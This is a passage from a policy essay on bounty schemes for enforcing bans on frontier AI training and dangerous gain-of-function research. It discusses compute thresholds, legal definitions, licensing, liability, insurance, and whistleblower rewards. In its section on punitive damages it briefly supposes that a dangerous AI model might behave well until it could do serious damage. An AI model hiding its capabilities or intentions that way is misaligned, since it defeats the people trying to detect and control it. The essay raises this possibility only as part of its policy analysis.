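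People outside a company may not know whether its models have passed the legal threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above the current generation of models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, has estimated that some models had already passed it. If specialists can disagree this much about well-known models, a bounty hunter is unlikely to prove that a secret one has passed the threshold without a source inside the company.

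A more basic problem is that the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold. The California legislature seems to have expected something like this, since it acknowledges in its findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose a significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

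Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with improving algorithms, but it would also cover more ordinary work as chips became cheaper. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law. A bounty statute would need a similar way to adjust its threshold, with enough notice that nobody had to abandon a lawful training run halfway through.

Developers also improve models after the initial training. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California counts the computing used for later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and other material modifications towards the total. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations at first and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards would therefore cross the threshold. But a developer can let a finished model spend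 longer on each problem, or run many copies of it together. This can make the system more capable without modifying the model, so the extra computing wouldn't count.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act tried to close another gap. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered certain models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" whose computing costs exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. This extra clause would have closed a loophole but made the law's scope less clear, because a court would have needed expert evidence to decide whether two models were similar enough. The final version uses California's definition instead.

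New York also changed its test for large developers from computing power to annual revenue above $500 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. An accountant can check revenue fairly easily, but a laboratory with a rich backer and no customers would not count as large, however dangerous its model. That gap may be tolerable in a disclosure law aimed at established companies, but it would be serious in a ban.

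### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research?

Biology has no equivalent of counting operations. Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), defines dangerous gain-of-function research by its aims, results and possible consequences. To meet the definition, research must make an infectious agent or toxin better able to cause disease or more transmissible. It must also "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes and be capable of causing "significant societal consequences".

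The seven outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or better able to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, keeps the seven outcomes but broadens the definition. It covers research that "has a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome, even if nobody intends that outcome and it never happens. The policy also adds animals and plants to the order's point about susceptible hosts, which mentions only humans. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.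 The policy bans federal funding for all of this work, and recipients who break its rules can lose their grants.

If a legislature copied this definition into a bounty statute, the technician who saw the real influenza protocol could prove some parts of the definition much more easily than others.

| Part of the definition | Could the technician show it? | Could a court establish it? |
|---|---|---|
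| The work uses a biological agent | Usually, from labels and stock records | Yes |
| The project seeks one of the outcomes | Yes, if a protocol or email states the aim | Yes, unless the scientist kept the aim to himself |
| The project achieves one of them | Only if she has seen the results | Usually, with an expert to explain the data |
| The project has a substantial risk of achieving one (2026 only) | No | Only by choosing between expert forecasts |
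| The research could cause significant negative societal consequences | No | Only by choosing between expert forecasts |

The last row causes the most trouble because every case depends on it. The executive order doesn't define these consequences, and the policy defines them very broadly. They include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, trade losses in agriculture, and combined damage to areas such as energy, tourism, hunting and fishing. They can also include an information hazard, meaning harm from what people could learn from the research. Another footnote says the harm should be weighed against the potential benefits for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, which a court can't do by finding facts alone.

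Some experiments are still easy to classify. Recreating the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic would fall under the last of the seven outcomes, and a genetic sequence could prove that someone had done it. Work on tuberculosis is harder to classify. A laboratory might make the bacterium resistant to a drug to learn how resistance develops. This achieves one of the outcomes, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so experts could reasonably disagree about the consequences for society.

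The policy also has a category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund if an independent board finds that it doesn't meet the full definition. An outcome counts as "potential" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define "non-trivial likelihood" or "substantial risk" numerically, so an experiment with a 10 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible might be forbidden or might only need a review.

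The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) calls the distinction between the two categories ambiguous, the definitions broad and the penalty high. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such research, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The same article quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the government intends to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

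Lipsitch had been happier with the 2024 policy that this one replaced. He gave it an A minus, partly because it was clearer and more specific than earlier guidance (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy starts from the possible consequences of the work. A list is much easier for a non-expert to use, because she only has to match a name on a vial. But a scientist can get round it by modifying a pathogen that isn't listed.

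For this reason, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson approves of the change in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He finds the wording clear and welcomes individual review of doubtful cases, since no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. This is a reasonable argument for a review board that can ask questions and request changes to an experiment, but a weaker one for a bounty statute, under which the researcher might first hear of the problem when a hunter demanded $10 million.

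The 2025 order had already affected a wide range of work. On 18 June 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told institutions in a notice to identify their own dangerous projects by 30 June, according to Elliott (2025). The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, and some antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

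No bounty hunters were involved here, which is also a reason not to expect too much from official discretion. An agency under political pressure can apply a broad rule broadly. But it can also reverse its decision when the evidence changes, whereas a bounty hunter with a good case has no reason to drop it.

### Should the boundary be "a little fuzzy"?

Extinction Bounties would deliberately leave some doubt about which AI work is illegal. Its *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development* helps explain why. It claims that AI is almost certainly the largest existential risk and that aligning a superintelligence, or making a system far more capable than humans pursue goals that humans accept, is almost certainly impossible. If these claims are right, scaring people away from work near the boundary would sacrifice little and may save everyone. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*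 lists the "chilling effect" among the scheme's advantages.

A vague boundary is also harder to work around. Developers facing a limit of 10²⁶ operations, for example, could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and spend the rest of their budget on better algorithms. Ride-hailing companies similarly competed with taxis for years without meeting the legal definition of a taxi.

The website is inconsistent about how precisely the law would define violations. Its page on the name "extinction bounties" says the law would have a "precise scope" and that only specifically listed practices would trigger a bounty. But its discussion of possible problems says that massive fines and poorly defined violations could deter useful research, including work on AI safety.

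Suppose a company expects to earn $3 million by fine-tuning an existing model to read hospital scans. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between the products the website would allow and the training it would punish. The company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a hunter will sue and, if one does, a 20 percent chance that the court will convict. With a fine of $50 million, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $5 million, so the company abandons the project. Under a compute threshold, its engineers could calculate the project's total compute in advance. If the chance that a suit led to a wrongful conviction fell to 1 percent, the expected penalty would be $250,000 and the project could go ahead.

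A vague boundary could also weaken enforcement. Bounty hunters would avoid doubtful cases, and insurers would struggle to set a premium for a vaguely defined offence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

Someone who accepts the website's assumptions could get most of what they want by banning more work in precise terms. If training runs slightly below 10²⁶ operations seem too dangerous, the limit could be 10²⁵. Everyone would still know the limit, and far fewer developers could train a powerful model just below it. The argument for vagueness is stronger for research on algorithms, much of which needs too little computing for any threshold to catch. But a vague rule there would threaten thousands of researchers doing ordinary work, and someone who earns $10 million from a conviction should not decide whom to pursue.

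### Punishing a missing licence or report

The legislature could instead require a licence for a broad class of work and make unlicensed work an offence. An expert agency would then decide in advance which experiments were too dangerous. The bounty hunter would only have to prove that someone did the work without a licence.

Suppose a bounty hunter spends $1 million on a case and earns a $3 million bounty if she wins. To prove dangerous gain-of-function research, she must persuade the court on three disputed points, with a 70 percent chance of success on each. If the points are independent, she wins 34 percent of the time and earns about $1.03 million on average, which barely covers her costs. To prove unlicensed work, she must establish two simpler facts, each with a 95 percent chance of success. She then wins 90 percent of the time and earns about $2.7 million on average.

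This resembles Landes and Posner's idea of having an agency interpret the law first, except that here the agency rules on each project separately. A licensed vaccine manufacturer could ignore the bounty hunters as long as it kept to its licence.

American biology rules already impose such duties. Under the July 2026 policy, scientists applying for federal money must state in writing whether their work meets the definitions. If ongoing research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. NIH (2026) has proposed a separate biosafety policy, open for comment until 19 October. Institutions would need an approved written assurance, valid for four years, and would have to report any incident, including possible exposures, in a laboratory at one of the two highest biosafety levels.

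Some of these duties are easier to check than others. A technician knows her laboratory's biosafety level, and the agency knows whether it received a report. But the 24-hour duty begins only when the research may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, so the court would still have to interpret that definition. It would also have to interpret the definition to decide whether a scientist's statement denying that his work is dangerous is false. Proving that takes an expert, although anyone can recognise when a statement is missing.

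A licence therefore needs a simpler trigger than the danger it is meant to control. It could depend on possessing certain pathogens, using a high-containment laboratory or operating more than a set number of AI chips. The Federal Select Agent Program comes fairly close, since it regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (May 2025), there was no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, and the programme was a partial exception. Outside that programme, federal rules generally didn't cover privately funded research.

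A pending bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to review high-risk biological research before the government funds it. The board's power would be much like licensing, but a privately funded laboratory could proceed without its approval.

For AI, a law could require developers to register a training run before it starts if it is expected to exceed a threshold. The report New York requires is due only when a developer releases the model, so it would come too late to prevent dangerous training and would never be due for a model kept secret. With advance registration, an engineer could report an unregistered run in its first week, without having to show what the finished model could do.

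Simple offences can also lead bounty hunters to pursue the wrong cases. If the fine for a missing licence were always $10 million, hunters would search public registers for laboratories that had renewed theirs two weeks late, because these would be much easier to find than secret ones. The law could give a laboratory 30 days to correct an honest lapse and reserve the large fine for those that never applied or gave false information. Telling an honest lapse from a deliberate one takes some judgement, but courts do this regularly, and it is much easier than predicting whether a virus could overwhelm hospitals.

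The licence also needs limits. Otherwise, a laboratory could obtain one for routine influenza work and then run the forbidden experiment under it. If the licence names the strains, procedures and purpose, the technician can compare it with the protocol the laboratory is using. She would again have to prove that the experiment was dangerous if the licence permitted only "influenza research" in general terms.

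## What if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for?

Licensing lets the state punish dangerous research before anyone gets hurt. Under liability, people decide for themselves which risks to take, then pay for any harm they cause. Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the state or the people taking the risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each approach costs to administer.

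Liability works well for ordinary accidents. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives the example of someone cutting down a tree that could hit his neighbour's garage. He knows more about the tree than a regulator would, he can probably pay for the garage, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and nobody has to go to court if the tree misses.

If an influenza experiment caused a pandemic, the laboratory could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, and the victims might never trace the virus back to it. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. It is less clear whether scientists or officials know more about the risk. The scientist knows the protocol best, but an official who has studied accidents at many laboratories may be better at judging the chance that the virus escapes.

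Only administrative cost clearly favours liability over regulation. Lawsuits happen only after harm, while regulators have to check many experiments that would never have hurt anyone. Lawsuits are still expensive, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that they cost at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

In a numerical example from the 1983 model, people could cause accidents costing between $10,000 and $100,000. If each person has $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, liability works better than a uniform safety standard. If each has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the standard works better, and adding liability to it achieves nothing because it leads nobody to take more care than the standard requires. Most laboratories could pay for a far smaller share of the harm from a pandemic than the people in this example could pay for the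 harm from their accidents.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call people judgment-proof if they can't pay all the damages they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since he loses everything either way. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear power plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant isn't worth the risk. It might also spend too little on the plant's safety.

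The gap can be far wider for dangerous research. In this invented example, a laboratory worth $20 million plans an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the expected harm is

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1 billion.

If the state catches half of all such experiments, the fine should be $1 billion ÷ 0.5, or $2 billion, before adding the enforcement costs in Hanson's formula. The laboratory can pay only 1 percent of that $2 billion.

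Liability would deter the laboratory even less. The pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm, but the laboratory would lose at most $20 million, and only if the pandemic happened. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of that, its expected cost is $2,000, even if victims could always trace the virus to the laboratory.

A negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they took too little care, reduces the problem slightly. Suppose an air filter costs $1,500 and halves the chance of a pandemic. If the laboratory were liable for any pandemic it caused, the filter would cut its expected liability only from $2,000 to $1,000, so it wouldn't buy one. If the courts treated working without the filter as negligent, buying it would remove the full $2,000, so the laboratory would buy it. But it wouldn't buy the filter if it cost $3,000, even though halving the risk is worth $500 million to everyone else.

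### Punishing the experiment itself

A penalty for the risky act is much less likely to exceed what the offender owns than a penalty for the harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, imagines an act that benefits someone by 50 and has a 10 percent chance of doing harm of 1,000. If he pays only when harm occurs, the threat won't deter him unless he has at least 500. If the state always fines him 100 for the act, the fine will deter him even if he has only 50.

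The same applies to the laboratory. If the state punishes the experiment itself and catches half the offenders, the expected penalty is half of $20 million, or $10 million. That is 5,000 times the expected cost of liability and enough to deter a laboratory that expects to gain $3 million.

So it may not matter that the laboratory can't pay the other 99 percent of the fine. A legislature that wants a complete ban only has to make the expected penalty larger than the offender's gain, as with the fines in Extinction Bounties, and most laboratories probably stand to gain far less than $1 billion.

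AI developers may be harder to deter because they could gain much more. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million expects to make $500 million from an illegal training run. If it can keep the profits after a conviction, even certain punishment won't deter it. If the authorities can stop the run and take the model, then at a detection probability of *p* the run is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × $500 million > *p* × $20 million.

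The authorities would have to catch more than 96 percent of such runs to deter the start-up. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the start-up has no more money to lose. Stopping the run before it produces a valuable model matters far more than the fine.

Penalties for risky acts also punish many people who would never have caused harm. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski find that these penalties deter as well as penalties for harm in a simple model, but punish more people. If 10,000 laboratories ran the experiment, the state would catch about 5,000, while on average only one of the 10,000 would have caused a pandemic.

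Regulators would also have to review all 10,000 projects. Even at $1 million per review, the total would be $10 billion, or 0.1 percent of the harm from one pandemic. Saving administrative costs is therefore a weak argument for liability here, although the burden on honest scientists still matters.

### When nobody agrees on the odds

These calculations assume a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic, but scientists dispute how dangerous such research is. The table changes only that probability.

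| Chance of a pandemic | Expected harm | Fine at 50% detection | Share a $20 million laboratory can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $20 million | 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | 100% |

If the true risk is 1 in a million, the laboratory can pay the whole fine. If it is 1 in 100 million, a useful vaccine experiment could easily be worth the risk.

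Even a record of 1,000 experiments without a pandemic is weak evidence that the risk per experiment is below 1 in 10,000. If the risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 experiments caused a pandemic.

Shavell thinks penalties for harm are more attractive when the state doesn't know how dangerous an act is, because the harm provides evidence. This is reasonable for an exposed electric wire, but few people would want to wait for a pandemic to learn how dangerous an experiment was. Disagreement about the risk is another reason to let an expert agency license the work, instead of leaving each estimate to a court.

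### Would compulsory insurance help?

Judgment-proof people have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Suppose an engineer with $300,000 could face a $1 million fine. If she bought full cover, 70 percent of her premium would pay for the $700,000 she could never have lost. In Shavell's 1986 model, even people who dislike risk go without insurance if they have few enough assets. This is a problem for Extinction Bounties, which expects careful engineers to insure themselves anyway.

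Compulsory insurance makes people pay for more of the risk they create. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance her expected liability is only $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, she pays a premium of $5,000.

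Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie have proposed using insurance to put a price on the risk of research. If the premium reflected the danger, scientists would have a reason to choose safer experiments. At a 1 in 100 million chance of a pandemic, the premium in the example would be about $100,000, which a funder might add to a grant. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $1 billion, and the laboratory would have to abandon the experiment.

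But insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $50 billion in capital can't lose more than that, even in a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a pandemic, the insurer could sell the laboratory a policy that nominally covers all the harm for $5 million ($50 billion ÷ 10,000) and still break even on average. That premium is only 0.5 percent of the expected harm of $1 billion. A government could avoid this by setting the price itself and charging the laboratory before the experiment, but it would need its own estimate of the risk.

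Insurance may also make laboratories less careful. In Shavell's nuclear example, a utility worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy. If its insurer can't tell how well it trains its staff, the utility may skimp on training, because the insurer would pay for an accident. Without insurance, it would at least have its own $200 million at stake. Similarly, an insurer can easily check whether a laboratory has installed an air filter, but may never find out whether the staff handle samples carelessly.

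Insuring the fine is more realistic than insuring the pandemic, because an insurer with $50 billion can pay a $2 billion fine. Hanson's scheme requires this insurance, but it could be expensive for honest laboratories. If an insurer thought a laboratory had a 1 percent chance of running the forbidden experiment, and a 50 percent chance of being caught if it did, the premium would be at least $10 million, which is half of everything the laboratory owns.

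Fine-insured bounties would also require a change in the law, since Shavell notes that people can't buy liability insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. Legislators forbid this insurance partly because they want the penalty to hurt the offender. A fine-insured bounty instead relies on the insurer to monitor the people it covers.

Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the policies, and Trout reports that some have begun to exclude AI risks. If insurance were compulsory and nobody sold it, even an honest developer would have to stop work. Extinction Bounties might support that outcome for frontier AI, but it would be a ban imposed by insurers rather than the legislature.

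### Using other people's money

Instead of requiring insurance, the state could require a minimum level of assets. Shavell finds that this can work better when insurers can't observe how careful their clients are. If an experiment is worth $30 million to a laboratory and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the laboratory would need at least $60 million to lose for the penalty to deter it. But small laboratories doing safe work might not qualify. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant has expected losses of $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude some companies that would have been willing to pay the $100,000.

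The law could also make a laboratory's owner or lender responsible for its fines. If the $20 million laboratory belonged to a university with $4 billion, the state could collect the full $2 billion fine. The university would then have a reason to ask what its scientists were doing. For an AI start-up, the responsible party might be its parent company or a large investor.

This works best if the richer party can see what the poorer one is doing. A small investor who learns about the company only from its annual report can't do much to prevent an illegal training run. Wealthy backers may also try to avoid liability by putting dangerous projects in separate companies with few assets. A bounty statute would need to let courts hold the people who control such a company liable. Otherwise, offenders could limit their losses by limiting the assets they put in it.

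### Punitive damages after a small accident

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for AI risks that nobody can insure. If an AI system caused a smaller accident, a court would also charge the developer for the disaster it had risked. Shavell explains that the usual economic argument for punitive damages is the same as the one for raising fines when some offenders escape. Weil's proposal instead addresses disasters after which nobody could collect damages.

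In the influenza example, suppose that one experiment in ten causes a minor accident, such as an infected worker who recovers without passing the virus on. Then 10,000 experiments would cause, on average, 1,000 minor accidents and one pandemic. Punitive damages would have to be $10 billion per minor accident to cover the $10 trillion of expected harm. The laboratory can still pay only $20 million, but it is much more likely to have to pay it.

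| What triggers the payment | Chance that the laboratory pays | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 |
| A minor accident | 1 in 10 | $2 million |
| The experiment itself, at 50% detection | 1 in 2 | $10 million |

Punitive damages would therefore be about 1,000 times as effective as ordinary liability in this example. They should work even better against the largest AI companies, which might be able to pay $10 billion.

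However, these penalties depend on a minor accident happening first. A pathogen might escape without warning, and a dangerous AI model might behave well until it could do serious damage. The court would also have to estimate how likely the minor accident was to become a catastrophe, which is the same disputed probability as before. Developers might also try to hide small accidents, especially if each one could cost them billions.

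Weil's proposal also pays only victims, so an engineer who discovered an illegal training run before it hurt anyone would have no claim.

Combining punitive damages with compulsory insurance could also be difficult, because American law sometimes forbids insuring against punitive damages. Without that insurance, a small developer would again have only its own assets to lose.

### Prison for those who cannot pay

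Shavell recommends using fines first and prison only when the offender has no money left, because fines mostly transfer money while prisons use up resources. This supports the plan in Extinction Bounties to jail people who can't pay the rest of their fine.

The threat of prison would also give people a reason to buy insurance. The engineer with $300,000 could ignore the other $700,000 of a $1 million fine if the court could take only her savings. She would have more reason to insure the full amount if she had to serve a prison sentence for whatever she couldn't pay.

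Extinction Bounties suggests that convicts could pay off their fines by working remotely from jail, since software engineers are well paid and often don't need an office. If the engineer could repay $100,000 a year, she would clear the $700,000 in seven years. But the court would presumably have to keep her away from the AI work that would pay her most, and supervising a skilled programmer with internet access might be hard.

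Prison has the advantage of stopping the offender from carrying on. A rich backer might treat even a large fine as a business expense, but he can't easily run an illegal laboratory from prison. But the state can't imprison a company, so prosecutors would have to prove which people were responsible. A technician who followed instructions shouldn't get the same sentence as the person who planned the experiment.

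Prison also has limits as a deterrent. A life sentence is the same punishment whether the experiment could kill a million people or everyone. It may have little effect on someone who thinks he is saving the world or who expects his government to protect him.

Prison creates a further problem for bounties because it produces no money. A hunter paid a share of the fine earns almost nothing from convicting a penniless scientist, however dangerous the experiment. Extinction Bounties focuses mainly on smart, well-funded offenders and says hunters would probably still find them worth pursuing. This may be true for most AI work, but a pathogen experiment could be cheap enough for someone with little money to run. The state would have to pay the bounties for catching such people.

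### Is this an argument for bounties?

A potential harm that nobody can pay for is a strong argument for rules that apply before the harm occurs, and it makes enforcing those rules more valuable. An informant who helps the state stop the influenza experiment before it begins prevents $1 billion of expected harm. The largest SEC-style reward, 30 percent of the $20 million the state could collect, would cost only $6 million.

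But the same calculation would justify spending $6 million on an inspector who stopped the experiment. The size of the harm makes every effective method of detection more valuable, so we can't use it to decide whether an informant or an inspector would be better at finding the laboratory.

Shavell favours private enforcement when people can easily identify violators, and public enforcement when someone has to search for them. He uses this to explain why public agencies usually enforce safety regulations. Most people can't enter a nuclear power plant to inspect it, and wouldn't know what to look for if they could.

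The technician is an exception, because she has already seen the protocol. Professional bounty hunters would have to search, as a public agency does. Shavell thinks searches needing this much effort may require large, coordinated organisations that share records and aim to prevent violations as well as punish them. Like the rarity of violations, this is a reason to pay insiders rather than replace inspectors with bounty hunters.

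A pandemic could kill the technician too, but that gives her little reason to report the experiment without a reward. If a pandemic killed one million of the world's 8.2 billion people, and she faced only the average risk, her chance of dying would be about 1 in 8,200. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth about $1,200 to her. Laboratory staff probably face a higher risk than most people, but their personal safety is still a weak reason to risk their careers. Concern for others might persuade her, although Shavell thinks witnesses generally have less reason to report than victims do.

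The state must also be able to verify her report. Shavell contrasts someone who claims damages for an injury, which usually leaves evidence, with someone who claims to have seen a speeding car. An unlicensed experiment that leaves samples and records is more like the injury.

When someone reports the work also matters more than it does for fraud, where the state can still recover the money years later. Once the influenza experiment is over, the laboratory has already taken the 1 in 10,000 risk, which is another reason to make it an offence to prepare such work.

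Sometimes no penalty will be large enough to deter the offender. Shavell gives the example of a reservoir that people might pollute without being caught. Building a fence around it makes more sense than threatening a fine. In dangerous research, the equivalent of the fence is controls on samples and computing clusters. When an offender isn't afraid of punishment, an insider's report helps only if the authorities can act on it in time.

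## How large should the reward be, and what else do informants need?

An insider will usually want a reward worth more than she expects to lose by coming forward. The state can't safely offer her more than the fine, because people could then profit by staging violations. If the reward is far smaller than the fine, the offender can afford to buy her silence.

### Staged violations

Suppose a laboratory can pay a fine of at most $10 million, and the state offers a tax-funded bounty of $25 million. The laboratory could run the forbidden experiment while a friend watches. The friend reports it and collects $25 million, the laboratory pays $10 million, and they share the remaining $15 million. Beri and Baker would prevent this by keeping the reward below the penalty.

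That works only if the offender pays the fine. If a penniless scientist is fined $10 million and the state funds a $3 million reward from taxes, a friend could report him and split the reward with him, even though it is well below the fine. The state could pay rewards only from the money it collects from offenders, but then nobody would earn anything by reporting him. A long prison sentence would make this collusion much less attractive, so tax-funded rewards seem safest for offences that also carry one.

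### Secret deals

A bounty smaller than the fine leaves room for a bribe. In Extinction Bounties' example, a secret training run carries a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty. If the laboratory offers the bounty hunter $15 million to stay silent, he gets $5 million more than the bounty and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any bribe between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off.

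If hunters discover half of all such training runs and always accept $15 million, the laboratory's expected penalty falls from $25 million to $7.5 million, and it can still finish its model.

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson explains why these blackmail deals may be hard to make. The offender's insurer, which would pay the fine, can't be sure that nobody else will find the same evidence, or that the hunter won't sell it to a rival. The hunter might be bluffing about having evidence, and recording the conversation to get proof of guilt. He can also keep demanding more money, so the insurer would have to spread the payments over time.

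The risk of another hunter matters most when many people know about the project. If there is an 80 percent chance that someone else will expose it anyway, the hunter's silence is worth only 20 percent of $50 million, or $10 million, which is no more than the bounty. If the chance is 10 percent, his silence is worth $45 million.

Hanson expects these obstacles to keep most bribes well below the fine. But if the fine is more than about three times the bounty, he would ban such deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. The fine in the example is five times the bounty, so the ban would apply unless the legislature raised the bounty to about $17 million. Hanson admits the ban might be hard to enforce.

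He worries less about amateurs who come across evidence by chance. They spend little on searching, so their blackmail wastes few resources, and he might allow it. This exception suits dangerous research poorly, because the amateur there is likely to be the engineer or technician with the best evidence. However much the laboratory pays for her silence, the research continues. The law could make it a crime to buy or sell silence, but neither side of a successful deal has much reason to reveal it.

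In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) argue that employees should be allowed to go straight to the authorities, because guilty managers can use a company's own reporting channel to find out who knows about a violation and bribe them.

### What should raise the reward?

The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati looks for the lowest reward that deters a violation. Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, allows for false reports that succeed as well as true ones that fail. To include both in the basic deterrence sum, let *v* be the chance that a laboratory pays the fine if it breaks the law, and *w* the chance that it pays if it obeys. Breaking the law is worthwhile when

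*g* > (*v* − *w*) × *f*.

First, the necessary reward rises with the offender's gain relative to the fine. If an experiment is worth $2 million and the fine is $10 million, *v* must exceed *w* by at least 20 percentage points. If a lesser offence is worth $500,000 and the fine is $1 million, the difference must be at least 50 points. The lesser offence may need a larger reward because more people have to report it.

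The reward should also be larger when the informant has more to lose and when a true report is more likely to fail. An engineer who would lose $6 million in future earnings, and has a 50 percent chance of being paid, needs a reward of more than $12 million, or 24 percent of a $50 million fine, to expect a net gain. If her chance is 30 percent, she needs more than $20 million, or 40 percent of the fine, which is above the SEC's maximum share.

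Givati suggests paying a young employee at a start-up more than an older one about to retire from a car manufacturer, even for the same information, because the young employee has more to lose. He found that the SEC's and the American tax authority's rules for setting rewards included neither this nor any other factor in his model.

Givati would respond to the risk of false reports by raising the reward, which is less intuitive. If false reports leave a law-abiding laboratory with a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine, obeying the law saves it $1 million less on average. A larger reward helps because, in his model, it attracts disproportionately more true reports than false ones.

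Givati's earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), however, finds that the optimal reward rises in some ranges and falls in others as either the personal cost or the risk of a false report increases. Beri and Baker cite it for the simpler claim that the optimal reward rises with personal cost. Givati's paper also finds that rewards are better than employing investigators when the risk of a false report is small, so the argument for rewards is weaker where false reports often succeed.

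Very large rewards can also stop employees from reporting problems internally. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the reward for reporting to the authorities at first makes employees more likely to report internally, but if the reward keeps rising, eventually nobody does. That could be harmful if telling the laboratory's safety officer would have stopped an experiment the same afternoon. *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* finds that rewards discourage internal reporting less among people who care about others.

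Managers may also respond to the reward. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who finds a safety flaw must decide whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward is too large, the manager keeps the flaw to himself and nobody fixes it. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) considers employers who turn down productive workers because they fear the workers will report a violation.

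These models are more worrying for accidental breaches than for deliberate ones. An engineer's complaint won't persuade managers to cancel a training run they already know is illegal, and it would be good if those managers had trouble hiring. A legislature could therefore reserve the largest rewards for reports of deliberate violations.

### What motivated 30 well-known whistleblowers?

The economic models explain little about why people come forward. Beri and Baker studied this in a random sample of 30 cases from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They collected 58 details about each case from interviews, news reports and academic work.

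| Finding | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Saw their career suffer | 43–57% |
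| Saw their career benefit | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges reflect missing information. For example, 17 people definitely suffered retaliation, and another three may have.

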